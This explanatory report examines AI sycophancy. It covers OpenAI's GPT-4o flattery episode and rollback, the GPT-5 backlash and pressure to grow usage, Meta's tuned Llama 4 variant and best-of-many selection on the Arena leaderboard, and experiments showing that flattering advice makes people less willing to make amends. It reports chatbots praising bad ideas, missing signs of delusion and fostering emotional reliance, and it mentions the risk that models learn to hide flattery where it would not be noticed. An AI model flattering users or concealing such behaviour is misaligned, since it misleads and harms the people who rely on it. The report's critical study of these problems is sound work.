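Georgetown Law puts some of the blame on cuts to safety work. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved a team that worked on controlling very capable AI, and the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had sharply reduced the time and resources for safety testing. These facts make carelessness more believable, but they don't show that the missing staff would have caught the flattery, since the Model Behavior team, which did notice it, was still there.

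### Whether commercial metrics overrode design

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI put performance metrics ahead of testers' impressions, and the company's own account of the decision supports them. OpenAI knew that some of its most experienced testers were uneasy about the update, but released it because the figures for user preference and daily return were good. Willison likewise thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' "vibe checks". Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, called the episode "far from just being a training methodology problem".

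The people who decided to release the update need not have been thinking about money. A product team can sincerely believe that the version people prefer is better, and it will usually be right. The commercial influence came earlier, when OpenAI adopted daily return as a measure of success and made users' choices a large part of training. After that, a manager who asked whether the update had worked would get an answer based on how many people came back.

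The Decoder reported a less charitable explanation from Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive. He said ChatGPT flattered people by design because users had reacted very badly to honest descriptions of their personalities. If he is right, the flattery began as a response to users and became excessive only in April. But Parakhin did not work at OpenAI, and his account is hard to reconcile with the company's published rules. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior at OpenAI, gave a milder explanation, writing on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users.

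OpenAI's own process is harder to credit for the rollback. The company says it monitored early usage and internal signals over the weekend, including user feedback. Based on usage alone, it would probably have kept the update, which had won on that measure. The difference was that many people with an audience were posting the model's ridiculous answers. They may also have seen what A/B testers could not, that the model gave the same praise to other people's bad ideas, such as a soggy cereal café. A person told that her idea is brilliant may be less pleased once she learns this.

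OpenAI might have caught the problem later without the public mockery, since its testers had already objected and it was working on a sycophancy test. But GG's history suggests that a slower correction would have left HH in place for weeks or months. The quick rollback therefore depended on HH being bad enough for people to mock it.

Adler told Goldman that training a model not to flatter might only teach it to avoid flattery "when it'll be obvious". Such a model could keep its high ratings without flattering users obviously enough for them to post screenshots. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher who studies trustworthy AI, told her that fully fixing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers train models.

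Some harms from an agreeable chatbot also appear too late for launch tests to detect. Later, families of users who had died sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's conduct. Eight states filed their own suits in October 2026, and many of their claims resembled those Meta had recently settled, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

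## GPT-5, the return of GPT-4o and OpenAI's push for users

After the April rollback, ChatGPT ran on GG, a version of GPT-4o that still flattered people, and the number of users kept rising. On 4 August 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, wrote that it was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March (quoted in Willison, 2025). Three days later OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. OpenAI was deliberately giving up a popular behaviour, so what happened next is good evidence of how free it was to do so.

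### The August statement and GPT-5

On the day of Turley's post, OpenAI published its statement that it judged ChatGPT by whether people came back, not by how long they stayed. OpenAI also admitted there that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. These reminders have little effect on a measure based on return visits, since someone who closes the app at midnight and opens it again at breakfast is still a daily user.

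The company added that since April it had changed how it used feedback, and that it was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether a user liked an answer in the moment. It did not explain the change, so outsiders had to judge it by the next model.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%, in line with the system card. Staff had written the test prompts to provoke flattery, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users encountered it. To lower the rate, OpenAI collected examples that would normally lead a model to agree too readily and trained GPT-5 not to. The company acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction, but said GPT-5 had made other measurable gains at the same time.

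User preferences still influenced the new system. GPT-5 was a group of models behind a *router*, a program that decides which one answers each message. OpenAI continuously trained the router on which answers people preferred, when they switched models, and measured correctness. Users could also choose among four preset personalities (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd), and OpenAI said all four met its internal standard on sycophancy.

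### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the reaction the largest user backlash in the company's history. Some people found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. Altman replied on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and OpenAI restored the old model for paying users, while free users stayed on GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reported that the reversal came within 24 hours. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that it came within days and that Altman would watch how many people used GPT-4o before deciding when to retire it.

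It is hard to tell how much of the anger was about flattery. OpenAI had removed the old models without warning, and soon raised the limits on how much paying users could use its reasoning models. Some users had also expected a bigger improvement in ability. Altman told reporters that "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout" and that OpenAI had assumed nearly everyone would be happy with an upgrade.

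He also said that only a very small percentage of users had intense relationships with a model. A small percentage of ChatGPT's users is still a lot of people. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculated that the first figure is equivalent to 560,000 people, which would make the second about 1.2 million.

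OpenAI's sales to developers grew in the same week that ChatGPT's most attached users were protesting. According to Altman, revenue from the company's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, roughly doubled in the two days after the launch.

OpenAI changed GPT-5's tone almost immediately. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported that the model would use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often, and that OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery. Both claims can be true if the tests measured the substance of answers, because a model can open with "good question" and then explain that the user's plan will fail. But if a model praises most questions, users learn little from the praise about whether theirs is good, and a stricter test might have counted it as flattery.

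### Code Orange

By October, outsiders had evidence that GPT-5 was safer. Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found GPT-5 much improved, but it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

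That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned this from four employees. OpenAI ranks its alerts from yellow through orange to red, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, and it had already used the orange level that spring, over sycophancy.

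Code Orange is stronger evidence of commercial pressure than anything in the April episode, because a senior manager linked the model's manner to a usage target in writing. However, the word "safer" comes from the reporters' paraphrase and may not have been Turley's. The target also did not require more flattery, since staff could have raised daily use with faster answers or better search.

OpenAI loosened some restrictions in the following weeks. In mid-October, Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could soon choose between tones such as "candid" and "quirky". He also promised that adults would be able to have erotic conversations, which OpenAI had banned since its dispute over Replika, but in January 2026 the company was still working on a version for adults. On 12 November 2025 it released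 GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) described the model as "warmer" and said that users wanted AI to be enjoyable to talk to as well as smart.

OpenAI loosened some restrictions but tightened its handling of users in distress. On 3 October it had updated GPT-5 Instant, the quick version that answers without lengthy reasoning, to recognise distress more reliably. It also began sending sensitive parts of conversations to that model even if the user had picked another non-reasoning model, such as GPT-4o. Subscribers therefore had GPT-4o back for most purposes, but not for those parts of their conversations.

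### Code red and the missed billion

On Monday 1 December Altman raised the alert to "code red". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including autonomous agents and advertising. The immediate cause was Google's new Gemini 3. Goldman (2025) recalled that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier.

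According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman's memo asked for better use of "user signals", such as the choices between paired responses that had shaped GPT-4o. Seven months after blaming the April update on giving too much weight to what users liked, OpenAI was asking staff to get more out of the same kind of data. A team could use the signals better without giving them more weight, by following them over months, as OpenAI had promised in August, or by ignoring them on questions where people tend to reward flattery.

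OpenAI forecast internally that it would need roughly $200 billion in annual revenue by 2030 to become profitable, about ten times its level at the end of 2025. It could still delay advertising because investors were willing to cover its losses while it grew. OpenAI used that freedom to win more users, though it could instead have accepted slower growth from a less warm chatbot.

OpenAI's leaders had hoped ChatGPT would reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, the company's main goal for the year, but according to The Information it had 910 million in early 2026. Growth had begun to slow with GPT-5. The leaders told investors that it had picked up again in 2026 thanks to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a warmer personality and were better at workplace tasks.

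ChatGPT's growth slowed after GPT-5. It gained 200 million weekly users in the four months before the release, or about 50 million a month, and 210 million in roughly the six months after. At the earlier pace it would have reached a billion by early 2026, so by this rough estimate it fell about 90 million, or 9%, short. A less flattering model can't explain the whole shortfall, because the same months included the botched launch and Gemini's gains, and a service with 700 million users has fewer people left to win over. ChatGPT's user total kept rising throughout, and by July 2026 OpenAI's models had more than a billion active users.

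Some of OpenAI's losses had little to do with how a chatbot talks to lonely people. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also missed several monthly sales targets in 2026, after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. Subscribers were still cancelling at a troubling rate, but the report gave no reason.

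### Retiring GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company said it had restored the model in August because some subscribers preferred its warmth and needed time to move their work, particularly creative work. It said GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered similar warmth, with a "Friendly" style and settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

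The remaining users protested again. When Altman appeared on a live podcast on 6 February, a week before the retirement, its hosts received thousands of messages about GPT-4o. Some users set out to build copies of it through the API, where it was still available. One wrote that every model could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some of these people could grieve as they would for a close friend. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement on the announced date.

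Fortune took the 0.1% figure to mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but OpenAI gave no number and ChatGPT probably had far more daily users than that. The percentage also understates demand, because free users had no access to GPT-4o and subscribers had to select it from a menu. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Even so, six months after the backlash, only a small minority of those who could use GPT-4o were using it every day.

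This is evidence against the view that the market determines what developers do, which implies that OpenAI had to keep GPT-4o or lose its users to a rival that offered something similar. But before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it had made the replacement warmer by giving it part of GPT-4o's manner, so the episode doesn't show how many people would have stayed with GPT-5 as released on 7 August.

OpenAI reversed some of its decisions about access and tone. It restored GPT-4o within days, though only for paying users. Within weeks it made GPT-5's tone warmer, and it later announced an end to the ban on erotic conversations. It also stopped removing models overnight and now generally keeps an old one for 90 days after its successor appears. It did not reverse its work on how its models respond to delusion and distress.

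### Changes of tone in 2026

Once GPT-4o had gone, OpenAI kept adjusting how ChatGPT talked, sometimes in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records that a new system prompt made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January, and that an update less than three weeks later made the same model "more measured and grounded". GPT-5.3 Instant followed on 3 March with fewer caveats and fewer "unnecessary dead ends", changes that OpenAI attributed directly to user feedback.

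Thirteen days later, OpenAI reduced what it called teaser-style phrasing, such as "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". Such phrasing holds back part of an answer so that the user will ask for it. It resembles the promise of one more thing, which drew the most extra messages in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment on goodbyes.

The release notes do not explain where the teasers came from. Training a model to avoid dead ends could teach it to finish on a hook, but the only evidence for that here is that the two updates came close together. Complaints about ChatGPT's endings are older than the teasers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected users' accounts of ChatGPT's flattery and found that some people thought its closing remarks were designed to maximise engagement. Users can only guess what the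 model was rewarded for, so their suspicion is weak evidence of intent. It is better evidence that the habit annoyed them, which may have been reason enough for OpenAI to cut it back.

User preferences also affected how long the models reasoned. In January, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's default reasoning time because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It said it runs experiments to find the balance between speed and quality for such settings.

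A change to GPT-5.5 Instant on 24 June could directly affect sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it was intended to help the model adapt when users add requirements or push back on an answer, instead of repeating itself. That is useful to someone shopping for a laptop who has just mentioned a budget. But a common test for sycophancy is to push back on a correct answer and see whether the model abandons it, so a model trained to adapt has to distinguish new requirements from unfounded objections. In August, OpenAI also clarified in its Model Spec how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

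OpenAI doesn't say in any of these notes how much weight user feedback carries in training. It says that feedback shaped GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, but this could mean that a team read complaints and rewrote its guidelines, or that it added thumbs-up ratings to the reward, which is a very different process.

### How sycophantic the newer models are

Users disagree about whether ChatGPT has improved. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* (September 2026; "glazing" is slang for excessive praise) reported that recent versions felt less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o, but raised the possibility that flattery had only become harder to spot.

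Independent tests are more systematic, although they measure different things. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) counted how often 17 models reversed their stance on a topic. OpenAI's models did so 12% of the time on average, about the same as Google's Gemini models at 11%. The averages were 35% for Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 40% for models from the French company Mistral. Models that did better in LM Arena's public votes tended to reverse themselves less. That is mild evidence that a developer can please voters without giving way to them, although more capable models may do better on both measures. The test would also miss a model that holds its position while heavily flattering the user. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which ChatGPT had stopped offering in February, was among the models that reversed themselves least, at 6.7%.

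Researchers often test models through the API, but most people use the app, where the company adds its own instructions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) put the same prompts to ChatGPT-5.3 and three rivals both ways and found that the results differed. A low sycophancy score through the API therefore may not hold for ChatGPT itself. Many of the prompts described personal quarrels in which the writer asks who was at fault. In one test, the researchers also retold a quarrel from the other side to catch models that side with whoever is asking. Neither study tested GPT-6, which OpenAI began to introduce in the everyday chatbot on 7 October 2026.

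OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in 2025, but *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for its August update, has no section on sycophancy. Anthropic does publish a score. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, against 1.77 for its predecessor, in about 4,000 automated investigations of each model. These scores are not an independent check because Anthropic graded its own models, but readers can use them to compare one release with the next.

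The GPT-5.6 card covers related harms, including emotional reliance, in which a model encourages unhealthy dependence on itself. OpenAI simulated long conversations with difficult users and measured the share of the model's messages that followed the company's safety policies.

| Share of messages within policy | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
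| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the model it replaced in all three categories. OpenAI judged only the drop on self-harm to be statistically significant, with violations rising from about 33 to 99 per 1,000 messages. The prompts were deliberately hard, so violation rates in ordinary use should be much lower.

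OpenAI released the model anyway. Its online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses in any of the three categories, and it promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. In April 2025 it had also given results from live users more weight than an internal warning. Those results measured whether people liked the model and came back, while the August 2026 results measured the harmful responses themselves.

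## Public leaderboards and Llama 4

OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 largely by its own tests and users. Developers also compete on public rankings run by outsiders, and the best known ranks chatbots by popular vote. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. GPT-4o did well there after OpenAI trained it heavily on users' choices. Any developer can enter a model, so the same voters' preferences can influence many companies at once.

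### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a question and gets answers from two unnamed models. She can continue the conversation before voting for one model, calling a tie or rating both as bad. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway her.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a relative of the system that ranks chess players. If the two models have ratings a and b, the formula is

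P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes so far, so it can rank models that voters have never compared directly. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 that a voter will prefer the higher-rated model. With a 100-point lead, voters prefer that model 64% of the time, and with a 10-point lead, 51%. In the version that *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) describes, a tie counts as half a win for each model. The formula has no term for accuracy, so a false statement loses a model votes only if voters notice it.

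### What a high place is worth

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were evaluating billions of dollars of investment based on Chatbot Arena scores. TechCrunch, in *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, reported that the leaderboard also influences product launches and public relations. Developers announce a first place the day they get it. In November 2024, Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and Google regained it on the 21st.

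The ranking has become a business. LMArena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, as Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. By June 2026, its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. This revenue comes from AI developers and other businesses, which pay for detailed analysis of how models perform with the site's visitors.

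### Two versions of Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025. In the announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta advertised one of them, Maverick, by citing a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experimental version wrote long, cheerful answers and was not the model Meta released for download.

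Two days after the release, the site published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. Its statement, quoted by Willison (2025), said Meta should have made clear that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site promised to change its rules and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time.

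A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one had been optimised for chat, according to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a report by The Verge. Meta had called the version experimental in its announcement, so it hadn't hidden the difference entirely. But a reader who saw the score beside the name Maverick would naturally assume it belonged to the model Meta had released.

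The fall of thirty places overstates the difference in ability, partly because neighbouring scores were often very close. *Llama 4 Maverick*, by the research group Epoch AI, ranks the released model 15th of 101 at the time of its release on the group's index, which combines the results of many tests. The experimental version probably owed much of its advantage with voters to its manner, which Meta could change without building a more capable model.

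The episode is mixed evidence about commercial pressure. Meta wanted a high score enough to prepare a version that voters would like. But it released a different version, which suggests that the ranking did not dictate its product.

### Picking the best of many

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 unnamed variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. Companies could see each variant's score privately and publish only the best.

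Choosing the highest of several scores overstates a model's strength, even if all the variants are equally good, because each score includes some luck. If every variant is exactly as strong as its opponents, its measured win rate after 1,000 votes typically misses the true 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, or 11 rating points. On average, the highest score among 27 such variants is about twice that error, or 22 points, too high. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

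| Identical variants tested | Average excess in the best score, 1,000 votes each | Average excess, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues checked this on the real site by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary elsewhere in the paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants.

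Arena answered that the simulation's figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. Arena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. It also argued, correctly, that the two copies' scores were within the published margins of error, but a company that publishes only its best result exploits luck within those margins.

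Arena's strongest point was that the gain fades as new votes arrive. If luck puts a variant's score 22 points too high after its first 1,000 votes, another 9,000 votes reduce the average error to about 2 points, but by then the developer has already received publicity for the higher score.

Real variants also differ from each other, so the winner may be one that voters truly prefer, and new votes would not remove all of its advantage. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best models. But "best" here means best liked by the site's visitors after a short exchange, so new votes correct for luck but not for selection based on popular taste.

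The dispute over fairness was less clear-cut. Singh and colleagues, many of whom worked at Cohere, found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some companies knew they could test many variants. Arena replied that any developer could do so, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. LMSYS (2024), the research group that first ran the site, had published rules for anonymous testing a year earlier. Yet Arena promised to state that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. Cohere sells language models and had entered the ranking, so its researchers had a stake in the answer too.

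### Learning the voters' taste

Developers whose models appear more often learn more about what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The data is useful for later rankings because questions recur. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

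To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained a small model three times, changing only how much of the training data came from the site. They then compared each version with a Llama model on 500 hard questions from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against the Llama model | Score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
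| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Wins more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. Arena objected that a language model, rather than human voters, had judged the answers. The objection is fair, but Singh and colleagues chose the test because its rankings had very closely matched the public's in earlier work. The direction of the effect is probably right, but the experiment can't show how many places a developer would gain on the real site.

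### Correcting for style and tone

Arena's researchers had noticed that manner affected the ranking. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry calculation, so that a vote depends on the strength of the two models plus a bonus for features such as length, headings, lists and bold type. For length, they used

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

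Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 0.33 for an answer of 40 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) against one of 20, but only 0.02 for 520 against 500. The leaderboard estimates the style bonus from the votes, and the rating that remains after removing this bonus is an estimate of how the model would do if both answers had the same style.

Length mattered most. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which used a later version of the calculation, gave length about eight times the weight of headings. After the original correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on hard questions.

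The later version also counted emojis and used a language model to classify each answer's tone. According to Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. They lost even to very negative answers, perhaps because some visitors ask to be made fun of. When the researchers controlled for tone, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose.

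These corrections are based on observational data, so they can't establish why an answer won. A longer answer may win because it explains more, and correcting for length then takes credit away from a model for being helpful. The corrections also cover only the features that somebody thought to count. If a chatbot calmly agrees with a user's mistaken theory in plain prose without emojis, none of them would adjust for the flattery.

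### The ranking in 2026

Arena has closed the loophole that Meta used. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Scores from anonymous testing stay marked "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Developers may still test several variants privately, and Arena still shares conversations with them to help them improve their models.

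Arena has also changed how it calculates its rankings. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records filters against suspicious voters and a correction for a bias towards the answer on the left. The changelog also implies that Arena corrects for style by default, since the company announced an exception for its search ranking. Arena has added measures on which a charming style helps less. In June 2026, it began ranking *agents*, models that carry out tasks with software tools, based on what happens during the work. In October, it added an index that measures failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished.

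In the main text ranking, the top models' scores are very close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 1527 points in the week to 22 November and Meta's Muse Wonder fourth on 1511. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place on 1503, level with Claude Opus 4.6, which had joined the ranking in February. By the formula, voters would prefer the first model to the seventh only about 53% of the time. Perhaps everyday questions no longer reveal much difference in ability between such models, in which case the style of their answers would have more influence on the order. With scores this close, the 22 points that the best of 27 variants could gain by luck would move a model up several places.

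Developers rarely describe how they use the ranking, so it is harder to establish whether they still tune for it. Amazon entered five dated versions of a model named "experimental chat" between October 2025 and March 2026. A company might do this to gather votes on successive training recipes, or because it updates its model every month. Developers' spending on Arena's analysis is better evidence that they want to know what voters like, but it doesn't show whether they use that information in training.

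### One jury for every developer

Suppose three rival companies each test ten equally accurate models on Arena, some more cheerful than others, and release the one with the highest score. If cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the cheerful models will lead by about 100 points, far more than luck would normally produce. All three companies will therefore probably release a cheerful model. None of them rewarded cheerfulness in training or copied a competitor, and each could honestly say it had picked its best model.

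This is selection inside a company, as with A/B tests, except that every company relies on the same voters. Without a shared ranking, one developer's users might favour warmth and another's brevity, and the models could become more different. Sharing voters also weakens the protection that competition offered in Collina and colleagues' theorem, which depends on developers being biased in different directions.

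Arena's researchers noted in 2025 that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than their predecessors. Developers may have trained them this way to rank higher on the leaderboard. A simpler explanation is that each developer trained on its own users' ratings, and those users also preferred expressive models. Even if the ranking didn't cause the change, it could have reinforced it.

A developer can rank low and still succeed commercially. In April 2025, The Decoder noted that Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below an older Qwen model, and Anthropic went on to win business from OpenAI among programmers and companies. Customers who can check whether code runs have less need for a ranking based on users' preferences. The ranking probably has the most influence on developers that sell to the general public or need to impress investors quickly.

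The people who run the ranking have some control over that pressure. When Arena stopped rewarding length, every developer that used the score to choose between models had less reason to favour the wordier one. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also corrects for length and formatting, and for loading time. Changes like these can alter what many companies select for at once, so none has to give up an advantage alone.

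## Experiments on what users prefer and what training on approval does

Votes on a public site only show which answers people choose, so researchers have used experiments to study how a flattering answer affects the person who receives it and what a model learns when a developer trains it on such choices. In these experiments, the researchers decide who talks to which chatbot and which behaviour earns a reward.

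### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March 2026, examines flattery in personal advice. It uses the term *social sycophancy* for a chatbot's approval of the user's conduct or character. A chatbot can flatter a user in this way while disagreeing with her, for example by telling a user who thinks she did something wrong that she did what was right for her.

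The researchers first gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice that columnists or Reddit users had already answered, and compared how often the models and the human advisers approved of what the person had done or planned to do. The human advisers approved in 39% of cases, and the models' reported average was 48% higher. This probably means 48 percentage points higher, or 87%, rather than 58%, because the researchers label each model's result with its difference from the human 39%.

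These rates cover only the replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which for the typical model was 885 of the 3,027. The rest gave advice without an outright verdict. When the researchers counted every reply, nine of the eleven models still gave outright approval more often than people did, while two small models, from Mistral and Alibaba, gave it less often.

A harder test used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum Am I The Asshole, where people describe a quarrel and readers judge who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models cleared the writer in 51% of them. One writer had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park with no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". A model that answered at random would also have cleared half of these writers, so this figure alone doesn't show whether the models were flattering people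 or judging poorly. The researchers also collected 6,560 statements in which people described harmful conduct, such as faking a supervisor's signature. The models approved of the conduct in 47% of their clear verdicts.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

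A single approving reply or conversation made people surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends. In the two experiments with imagined quarrels, belief in being right rose by 62% and 43%, and willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%. For people's own quarrels, belief in being right rose by 25% and willingness to make amends fell by 10%. Participants who imagined a quarrel also wrote to the other person in it, and 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the approving one.

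Participants preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to ask it for similar advice again. Few seem to have recognised the flattery. When participants described the replies in their own words, 7% of those who received the flattering version called it objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who received the critical version. A developer collecting ratings after such conversations would see satisfied users and hardly any complaints of bias.

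The size of this preference matters for the argument about market pressure, but the study's design makes it hard to interpret. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instructed one version of GPT-4o in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They did not include a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap in certainty may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves.

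In the live chats, willingness to return was about 5.3 out of 7 for the flattering chatbot and about 4.7 for the one that had to condemn the user, if the reported differences of 13% and 0.61 points are both right. The gap would probably be smaller for a company choosing between flattery and candour, because a candid chatbot would agree with users when they were right and object only when they were wrong.

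Even a small loss can influence a company, though. OpenAI's Code Orange aimed to raise daily users by 5%, so its managers would care about a feature that seemed to make people 13% more willing to come back. But the participants stated their willingness after only one conversation, and nobody checked whether they returned.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy, and that market forces alone are unlikely to fix it. OpenAI did train GPT-5 to flatter less despite this incentive, but it then made the model warmer when users complained, which is the kind of pressure the researchers had in mind. In one of the researchers' experiments, rewriting the replies in the tone of a close friend had no significant effect on people's judgement of the quarrel or their wish to return, which suggests that warmth and flattery are separable. If that holds outside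 the experiment, a developer could make an AI friendly without making it approve of everything, but friendliness might bring back fewer people than approval would.

### A month with ChatGPT

Habits take longer than one conversation to form. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the month-long trial of 981 people in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst outcomes. Seven of the eleven authors worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and four at OpenAI.

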